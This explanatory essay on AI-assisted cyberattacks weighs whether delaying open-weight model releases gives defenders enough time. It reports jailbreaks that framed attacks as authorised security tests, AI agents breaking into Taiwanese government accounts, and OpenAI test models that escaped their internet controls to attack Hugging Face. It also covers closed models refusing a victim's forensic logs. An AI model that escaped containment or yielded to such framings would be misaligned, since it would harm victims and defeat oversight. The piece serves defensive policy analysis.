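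The logs of one session in May contain no human instructions after the first. The model tried a public exploit on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. When that failed, it compared ten kinds of software and switched to n8n, which automates office tasks. Both exploits depended on settings that the targets didn't have, and the attacker had more success working by hand.

| Software attacked | Who ran the attack | Result |
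|---|---|---|
| Langflow | DeepSeek | Found 84 systems, broke into none |
| n8n | DeepSeek | Sampled about 100 systems, broke into none |
| Citrix NetScaler | The attacker | Stole data from three organisations |
| Marimo | The attacker | Ran commands on 11 systems |

DeepSeek may have helped with the successful attacks indirectly, because the attacker also used it to pick exploitable flaws out of security news. A closed model may have helped too. Unit 42 found signs that the attacker had run OpenAI's coding tool Codex in the folders that held the exploits, but found no chat logs. Unit 42 says the automated search did hundreds of hours of human work in a few minutes. That estimate seems too high, since the search found only three vulnerable n8n systems.

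TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, found that state-linked Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after adopting DeepSeek and other open models, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, which carries a Bloomberg report. TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs from the attackers. One group wrote exploits with DeepSeek, and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek. The increase was in attacks carried out, not necessarily in successful break-ins, and the groups may have had other reasons to attack more often.

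### Why attackers chose it

Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, told Bloomberg that attackers want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to get around. The Zhuhai case fits that account, because closed models were harder for the attackers to use but not completely out of reach. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had already disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign.

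TeamT5 had not recorded any attack that used Kimi K3, which is more capable than DeepSeek's models, and its researchers think hackers can't afford to run it. Some attackers will therefore keep using older, cheaper models for a while after a better open-weight model comes out. Defenders have longer than the lag to prepare for those attackers, but not for well-funded ones.

The Zhuhai attacker used DeepSeek's own API rather than a private copy of the model, so DeepSeek could have monitored or closed the account. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article, says the developers of Chinese models don't report criminal misuse, which makes it hard for outsiders to know how often the companies act on it. Stricter monitoring by DeepSeek would have hindered this attacker, at least until the attacker moved to a copy on a rented server.

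In June, about a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Axios cited Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint and screenshots of the forums. Some hackers had persuaded the model to explain how to get around its own limits. Others only had to claim that they were protecting their company.

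Roye Bass of the security firm Halcyon told Axios that criminals already buy malicious chatbots, jailbreak prompts and stolen API keys from one another, and that GLM-5.2 lets them make their own tools instead. None of this ties GLM-5.2 to a particular attack. Baker added that many of the AI-written exploits and malware researchers had found weren't very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

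### The attack on Taiwan's government

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream described a four-day attack on an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Dream had found an online archive of 1,395 working files. The attackers built their system from Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, another free agent program, and at times ran eight AI agents at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*.

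Dream couldn't determine which model the attackers had used. News reports often call this an attack with open-source AI, but "open-source" describes the two agent programs, either of which can work with an open-weight or a closed model. The attackers got around the model's safeguards by presenting the attack as an authorised security test. This doesn't show which kind of model they used, because the same excuse has worked on both.

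AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems in 12 waves, using the results of each to plan the next. They took over more than 85 accounts and copied at least 2,564 records about people. The most detailed account of the attack is The Insider's *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов*, which draws on Dream's report.

The agents got in through basic security mistakes. One government application still had three hidden testing interfaces that logged in anyone who sent a request. Another interface gave out staff names without requiring a password, and the agents then guessed predictable passwords based on employee numbers. They got into 12 accounts at first and another 73 after spotting more patterns. Of the 85 accounts, 84 also worked on an internal system, because it did not require a second proof of identity.

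The more sophisticated work achieved less. The system downloaded sample code for the government's login service and found several possible flaws in it, but none led to a confirmed break-in. It also uploaded a program for controlling a server, but another login check stopped the program from running. The AI helped mainly by trying many routes at once and dropping the ones that failed. A competent human team could probably have exploited the same weaknesses, though more slowly.

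A head start for defenders would have done little to prevent this attack, because attackers didn't need a frontier model to exploit the government's weak passwords and lack of a second login check.

Accounts differ on how much of the attack people carried out themselves. Dream called it "near-autonomous", but also said that building such a system takes careful tuning (CyberScoop, *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*). Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that an attack took place in July and said the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*). The ministry said the attack came from overseas and did not mention China. Dream suspected a Chinese link because the operators wrote in Simplified Chinese.

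Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders can't check the details. The company works with governments, according to SecurityBrief Asia, so it benefits commercially from reports of a frightening attack on one. The ministry's statement makes it unlikely that Dream invented the attack, but it doesn't confirm how independently the agents acted.

### Attacks with closed models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that September to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers pretended to be legitimate analysts and got into only a few of them, according to Infobae's *Hackers chinos duplicaron sus ciberataques tras integrar DeepSeek en sus operaciones* (2026). Anthropic called it the first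 large attack carried out without substantial human intervention, though CyberScoop reports that researchers thought it still needed significant human work.

The Taiwan attack came about ten months later and looks similar. The attackers may have used a closed model again, but if they used an open-weight one, ten months would be a rough measure of how long this kind of attack took to spread to open-weight models.

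Attackers have used closed models for smaller jobs too. The security firm TeamT5 found that a group called Slime22 broke into a Taiwanese technology company and then used Claude Code to move around inside its systems. CyCraft, another security firm, found that a company selling hacking software had asked ChatGPT for help decrypting messages stolen from a Western think tank.

All of these attacks used models open to the public, so gated access did not apply. To protect a head start, developers therefore have to police their public models as well.

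Companies that host closed models can cut off an attacker once they notice an attack, but nobody can cut off an attacker who runs a private copy of an open-weight model. Anthropic stopped the campaign it had detected, and OpenAI disabled the account linked to the Zhuhai attacker, who had sent Codex traffic through another company's service to make it harder to trace. These measures limit the damage but don't always prevent it. The attackers Anthropic stopped had already got into some organisations.

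Attackers can also hide by stealing access to someone else's model. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and attackers sent it their full instructions. They told the model to find targets, steal passwords and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. Symantec saw only the plan, because the decoy didn't carry it out.

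The attackers looked for both privately run models and servers connected to a company's paid account. A provider that detects the abuse would trace it to the victim and might ban the victim instead of the attackers. The attackers also get much of the secrecy of a private model without buying or renting hardware.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open-weight models. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

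Hugging Face's AI system detected the break-in. The intruders had taken more than 17,000 actions, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, and the security team had to work out what they had done. The team first sent the logs to closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands.

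The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The disclosure, as quoted by The Stack, also lists as an advantage that the attackers' data stayed on the company's own systems.

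Claude's safeguards therefore let through attackers who posed as testers but blocked a genuine victim. One likely reason is that an attacker can break the work into harmless-looking requests, while an investigator has to submit the evidence as it is. Programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak can give approved teams a model that refuses fewer requests, but a team can't wait for approval in the middle of an attack.

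The case supports releasing open-weight models for defence, but not necessarily the most dangerous models, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for this work despite being about four months behind the frontier in hacking. Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so it has an interest in showing that they are useful.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this was overstated. He said a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a criminal gang can. Both points can be true, because a company with a skilled security team can use a new model straight away, but most hospitals don't have such a team.

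Z.ai also reports defensive use of its GLM models. It says they have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity, including some in Linux and in widely used VMware and Apache software. This is Z.ai's own count, and it includes flaws whether or not they have been fixed. According to Axios, Z.ai has also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

### What case reports miss

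Investigators learned about many of these attacks because the attackers were careless, so more careful attackers would be missing from this record. The Zhuhai attacker's AI agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed everything in that folder. Dream found its archive online, and the screenshots of the hacking-software company were on a public shared drive. Trend Micro reconstructed break-ins at six Mexican government bodies partly from leaked conversations with an AI agent.

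Victims also usually can't tell which model helped with an attack, because the commands that reach their network look much the same whether they came from DeepSeek, Claude or a person. Dream couldn't identify the model even though it had the attackers' own files.

Developers of closed models have records of how their models are used, and some publish reports of misuse. They have no such records when someone runs an open model on a private machine. Counting published cases would therefore make closed models look more popular with attackers than they are. Security companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have a reason to pick dramatic ones.

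A lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks happened. If each attack with a privately run model had a 2% chance of becoming public with the model identified, fifty such attacks would produce no reports 36% of the time.

A rise in attacks or in published flaws doesn't show which models people used. In October an executive at Palo Alto Networks described a surge in attacks involving AI and warned that attackers were retraining open-weight models (Toyo Keizai, *弓矢で機関銃には勝てない…一瞬でデータ流出するサイバー攻撃の脅威 パロアルトネットCIOが語る｢AI対AI｣の防衛戦略*). The company sells protection against such attacks. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered the danger after a run of critical flaws that month.

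Investigators can still trace other parts of an attack, such as servers and web addresses. In August the US Justice Department seized the domains behind a scanning platform that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used. Lee points out that people built the platform years before anyone gave this work to AI agents. Seizing domains can disrupt an attacker who runs a private model, but the attacker keeps the model and can start again elsewhere.

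Attacks are also reported late. The Taiwan attack became public after about six weeks, and the Zhuhai attacker's May session after nearly three months. None of the attacks described here is known to have involved GLM-5.3, whose weights came out at the end of August, but attacks from late autumn that used it could easily still be unreported.

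## Whether the head start is long enough

A rough calculation can show how long defenders have, though reports of real attacks don't. The maker of a self-updating browser can probably protect its users within a four-month lag. Protecting company servers takes about six months, and protecting hospital or factory equipment takes close to a year. Some biological protections take longer than any measured lag.

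### Adding up the steps

If *L* is the lag, defenders have this much time to spare:

*U = L − (A + F + W + R + I)*.

*A* is the time it takes to get access to the restricted model, *F* to find the flaws, *W* to write the fixes, *R* to release them and *I* to get them installed. If *U* is negative, an open-weight model with the same ability arrives before users have the fixes.

| Step (weeks) | Self-updating browser | Company servers | Hospital or industrial equipment |
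|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Finding flaws | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Writing fixes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Releasing them | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Installing them | 1.5 | 6 | 26 |
| Total | 10.5 (2.4 months) | 26.5 (6.1 months) | 48.5 (11.2 months) |

Most of these figures come from 2026. Project Glasswing's launch partners had access from the announcement, IBM joined six weeks later, and the second large group joined eight weeks after the announcement. The partners had been searching for about six weeks when Anthropic reported more than 10,000 flaws. Serious flaws take two weeks to fix on average, according to Anthropic. Firefox releases updates weekly. A company that publishes fixes every quarter, as Oracle does, holds a finished fix for about six and a half weeks on average before releasing it.

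The browser installation time of 11 days is taken from Microsoft's managed update service, which forces a restart after that long. The server installation time is Verizon's median of 43 days. The 26 weeks for equipment is an assumption. If the owner stops a machine for maintenance once a year, a new fix waits six months on average.

| Months to spare | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
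| Self-updating browser | 1.6 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Company servers | −2.1 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Hospital or industrial equipment | −7.2 | −4.2 | −1.2 |

The result for equipment doesn't depend much on the assumed maintenance schedule. The first four steps take 5.2 months, so a four-month lag ends before installation can start, and a seven-month lag leaves less than two months for it.

The sum treats each step as starting when the previous one ends. In practice a team fixes its first flaws while it is still looking for others, so some protection arrives earlier. Backlogs delay protection. One fix takes two weeks, but a team that receives 50 serious reports and can fix two a week needs 25 weeks to fix them all.

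The programmer who writes as jyn argued in September 2026 that installing fixes had become the hard part. Updating critical systems often requires someone on site or a careful staged rollout to avoid downtime. Fixes to Linux also don't protect a power grid that still runs Windows Server 2012.

Attackers may get a comparable model before any open release, for example by stealing one. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that a defender finishes first:

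*P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^−(μ + λ)τ)*.

Here *μ* is the yearly rate at which defenders complete the whole process, *λ* is the yearly rate at which attackers obtain a substitute by some other route, and *τ* is the number of years until public release. The results below use the totals from the first table and Commey's illustrative value of 0.95 for *λ*.

| Chance of finishing first | 4-month lag | 10-month lag |
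|---|---|---|
| Self-updating browser | 72% | 83% |
| Company servers | 42% | 61% |
| Hospital or industrial equipment | 26% | 43% |

These percentages are probably too low, because Commey's rate includes rival open releases, which the lag already counts. They are still useful for comparing remedies. Halving the time that company servers need would raise their chance under a four-month lag from 42% to 65%, which is slightly better than keeping the slow process and extending the lag to ten months.

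### Biological protections

In biology, the slow steps are making rules and medicines. The two screening times below are illustrative assumptions, and the vaccine time is historical.

| Protection | Months needed | Spare with a 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the checks at a DNA supplier that already screens orders | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Developing and authorising a new vaccine | 10.7 | −6.7 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
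| Requiring every supplier in a country to screen | 18 | −14 | −11 | −8 |

The vaccine figure is for Covid-19. Britain authorised the first vaccine backed by large trials in December 2020, nearly eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, and most people waited months longer for a dose. Vaccine developers also knew which virus they were targeting, but defenders preparing for misuse of a new AI model wouldn't know which pathogen an attacker will choose. Toner therefore suggests working on protections that cover many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, broad antiviral drugs and factories that can quickly switch to a new product.

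Political decisions can undo a screening rule. Toner cites the rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as an example to follow. Mondaq notes that President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

Defenders have more time in biology than the table suggests, because an attacker who gets a capable model still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, which adds to the lag. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, by contrast, GLM-5.3 needed two days at most.

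Preparation can also begin before a dangerous model exists. Toner argued in 2025 that the time to prepare for models that help novices make known pathogens had already started, because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to doing so. That gave defenders more than a year by the end of 2026, which is enough time for an effort as fast as the one against Covid-19, if someone started it.

### Old flaws and new ones

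Defenders can use a head start to fix some of the flaws that have built up in a program over many years, but new code will keep introducing more.

Suppose a program starts with *F₀* flaws that a given model could find. Each month defenders remove a share *φ* of those remaining and programmers add *n* new ones. After *t* months the number left is

*F(t) = n/φ + (F₀ − n/φ)(1 − φ)ᵗ*.

If there are 1,000 flaws at the start, 20 new ones appear each month and a team removes a fifth of the total each month, 469 remain after four months, 289 after seven and 197 after ten. The number never falls below *n/φ*, which here is 20/0.2 = 100.

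In the long run, that floor matters more than the length of the lag. Halving the flow of new flaws would lower the floor from 100 to 50. Developers can do this by running the best available model on new code before they ship it. jyn also recommends formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program does what it should. jyn also wants programmers to stop using C and C++ for new code because those languages allow many memory errors.

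Each large jump in ability may let models find flaws that earlier ones missed. If such jumps came every four months, companies that need six months to protect their servers would still be installing one round of fixes when the next began.

Having a newer model than attackers can download helps defenders with code they are still updating, but much less with old equipment whose makers no longer issue fixes.

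### Preparing for the spread or preventing it

Toner's case for an "adaptation buffer" rests on a distinction between two kinds of target. A frontier target is the best models at any given time, which governments can watch because few companies can afford to train them. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Such an ability keeps getting cheaper to develop, so Toner compares controlling it to policing a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Anyone with a large enough plot of land would eventually come under scrutiny, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

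Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already made a similar argument and sorted the protections by when they take effect. Using the example of a criminal who sends convincing fake emails to steal a company's secrets, they describe three kinds:

- **Avoiding the attack.** The company makes its staff's contact details harder to find.
- **Defending against it.** It trains staff to recognise fake emails and lets very few people open the most sensitive files.
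- **Remedying the harm.** It keeps some false documents on its servers, so that whatever the thief sells is less reliable.

For attacks on infrastructure, the remedies they list include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. These change how long a head start defenders need, because they don't depend on finding any particular flaw. A hospital with good backups and a practised plan for working without its computers is better off whichever flaw the attacker used, and it doesn't have to wait for a fix.

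Some harms, such as deaths in a pandemic, can't be reversed the way a power outage can. Toner also accepts that preparation may fail if AI advances so fast that several new threats emerge within a few years.

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI draws a stricter conclusion. He told TechCrunch that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web. No lag in the table gives hospitals enough time, which supports his view.

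The usual reply is that nobody can enforce such a rule for long. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controlling nuclear weapons took inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because those weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI weights have no such bottleneck. If the US and Europe banned the hosting of GLM-5.3-Flash, jyn expects it would reappear on file-sharing sites. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* favors putting more effort into hardening systems against misuse and monitoring them, as banks do to fight fraud.

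These replies are convincing against a permanent ban, but they don't show that delay is useless. Toner wants to keep the present delay between closed models and open equivalents. A company that withholds dangerous weights for a year gives slow defenders a year to prepare, unless a rival releases something similar first. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also treats preparation as an addition to governing advanced models, because even the strongest safeguards will miss some threats.

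### Who gains from an open release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, as NTIA also argued that year. They found too little research to measure that risk for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and found that people who disagreed about the danger had often studied different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

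That judgement depends heavily on what a release is compared with. If GLM-5.3, for example, is roughly as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, its release added little to what AI models could do but much more to what an attacker without approved access could do. The second comparison is the one that matters for misuse.

Saxe adds in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that closed developers log what their users do, so an attacker who uses a closed model risks exposing their methods and targets in a later investigation. Running a private copy of an open-weight model removes that risk. But some attackers accept the risk, as the one in Zhuhai did by using DeepSeek's own API.

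People who favour openness reply that withholding a model delays defenders too. Commey makes this precise. If a group obtains a substitute at a yearly rate *λ*, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is

*e^−λt*,

and an immediate open release would have helped only in that case. With Commey's illustrative rates, after one year 39% of well-resourced attackers would still lack a substitute, compared with 50% of ordinary defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, release helps the defenders more. Unskilled attackers, however, have almost no other way to get the capability, so release gives them nearly its full benefit. The argument for openness is therefore strongest where states are the main worry and weakest where amateurs are.

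Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has also argued that open-weight models strengthen AI security, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models. Hugging Face's experience independently supports part of his claim, because the company relied on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face.

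Open-weight models mostly speed up the early steps, though. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts they will be useful for sorting reports, drafting fixes and examining code that a company can't send to an outside provider. It also warns that a cheap model that produces more false reports can cost more overall. Even if open-weight models cut the time to find flaws and write fixes to zero, the remaining steps would still take 18.5 weeks (slightly over four months) on company servers.

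Another objection is that gated access favours organisations that are already powerful. Srinivas Mukkamala of Securin told SC Media that it could divide the world into "haves and have-nots", and he wants governments to treat AI access as a public good, like access to vaccines. Commey points out that gating protects a developer's subscription income whether or not it improves security, so a developer may restrict a model more than is good for the public.

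The reply is that every extra user is another possible source of leaks, and that a hospital without security staff would gain little from access to Mythos Preview. Both points are reasons to admit the companies that make hospital equipment before the hospitals, but not to leave those companies until the second round.

Commey also compared permanent control, early access for defenders followed by open release, immediate open release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost no safeguards. Early access did best in the main example. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, open release with safeguards did best most often, in 43.6% of cases, followed by early access in 31.3% and permanent control in 18.3%. These percentages don't account for how likely each combination is. When Commey allowed a wider range of values, permanent control did best in 32.3% of cases. The ranking depends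 on quantities that nobody has measured, including how long defenders with access to a model take to get protections installed.

### Ways to gain time

Axios reported that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, partly to strengthen the model's safety controls. Two weeks is about as long as it takes to write one serious fix, and a third of the median time Verizon reported for installing one. But within days of the launch, according to Kumari, several developers had published versions with weakened refusals. A version that Anthropic altered itself refused about 2% to 3% of harmful requests on two tests, down from over 90%.

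Longer delays are possible. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. If Z.ai had waited that long, GLM-5.3's weights would have come out in May 2027, almost 13 months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. That would have been long enough even for the hospital equipment in the calculation. But the extra time would have ended as soon as another company released a comparable model. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so if that model is as good at hacking, waiting would have added about ten weeks after GLM-5.3's actual release date.

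A delay gives defenders an advantage only if attackers can't use the model in the meantime. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launch, but anyone could use the hosted model from the first day. Commey recommends ending a delay when defenders reach agreed milestones, such as tested fixes for important software, instead of on a preset date.

**Testing before release** gives defenders a warning even when nobody has the power to stop the release. The British and American institutes' study of Kimi K3 gave such a warning in July, but only days before the weights came out. According to Kumari, Anthropic wants governments to test GLM-5.3's successors independently. Tse and colleagues recommend more testing the closer a model is to the closed frontier, and outside audits for an open-weight model that would exceed it. They also want developers to repeat the tests after any important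 change to a model's training or tools.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A green model is safe to publish even with its safeguards removed. Developers should stage or restrict the release of a yellow model, and should not release a red model until they have reassessed it. The boundaries should be stricter than for closed models. Yellow models are the difficult case, because the restrictions end once a staged release makes the weights public. The framework is voluntary, and Z.ai helped write it only after releasing GLM-5.3.

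**Bringing in more defenders sooner** would help in some cases. If the companies that make server software had access from the first day, the total for servers would fall from 6.1 months to 4.7. The same change would cut the total for equipment from 11.2 months to 9.3, which is shorter than a ten-month lag but longer than a seven-month one. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that Gold Eagle has begun accepting reports but has published nothing about how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

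Paying to install fixes would shorten the longest step. jyn wants governments to set deadlines for fixing flaws and to fund the work, especially at hospitals and in local government. However, jyn also proposes discouraging remote updates to critical systems and requiring someone to be there in person, which would make tampering harder but slow every fix.

**Limits on distillation and chips** could lengthen the lag. By the earlier estimate, each halving of open-weight developers' computing power adds about three to eight months to it. Ending distillation could add about 13 months if distillation explains all of DeepSeek V4 Pro's unexpectedly short lag, but would add nothing if copied methods explain it. Neither measure affects weights that are already public. US chip policy has both loosened and tightened. In January 2026, according to Commey, a new rule replaced the presumption against selling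 Nvidia's H200-class chips to China with case-by-case review, and in November the government announced further limits.

The US has also briefly restricted exports of the models themselves, in this case Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. It lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards, according to SC Media. Such restrictions shut out foreign defenders as well as foreign attackers, and they can slow a Chinese release only by making distillation harder.

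### What governments have decided

The testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 did not cover open-weight models. President Trump had ordered a voluntary programme on 2 June under which companies can give the government early access to advanced models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework also includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

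That may have changed. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited reports that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models in its testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found in September that the administration still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had included them. The programme is voluntary, so Chinese developers could ignore it either way, but CAISI can still test their models, as it did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

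Officials and companies disagree about whether to go further. The Straits Times reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of open and closed models, which would also apply to some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

Chinese President Xi Jinping has backed the open release of model weights while calling for "human control" over AI, and Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, Graham Webster of Stanford told TechCrunch. The rules for public AI services require security assessments in some cases, but the government can't use them to recall copies held abroad. A national standards committee has issued guidance asking developers and open-source communities to warn users of risks and specify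 prohibited uses, but a criminal with a private copy can ignore it.

The European Union expects more of developers. Under the AI Act's Code of Practice, as Tse and colleagues describe it, the developer of an open model that poses systemic risk has to test it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can become subject to a developer's duties. The code therefore covers companies that modify models openly, but is much harder to apply to someone who anonymously posts a version with its refusals removed.

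Britain's AISI recommends combining several protections for open-weight models because none guarantees safety. It has not called for a ban on the models. The country's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to get basic security right and to use AI in their defences.
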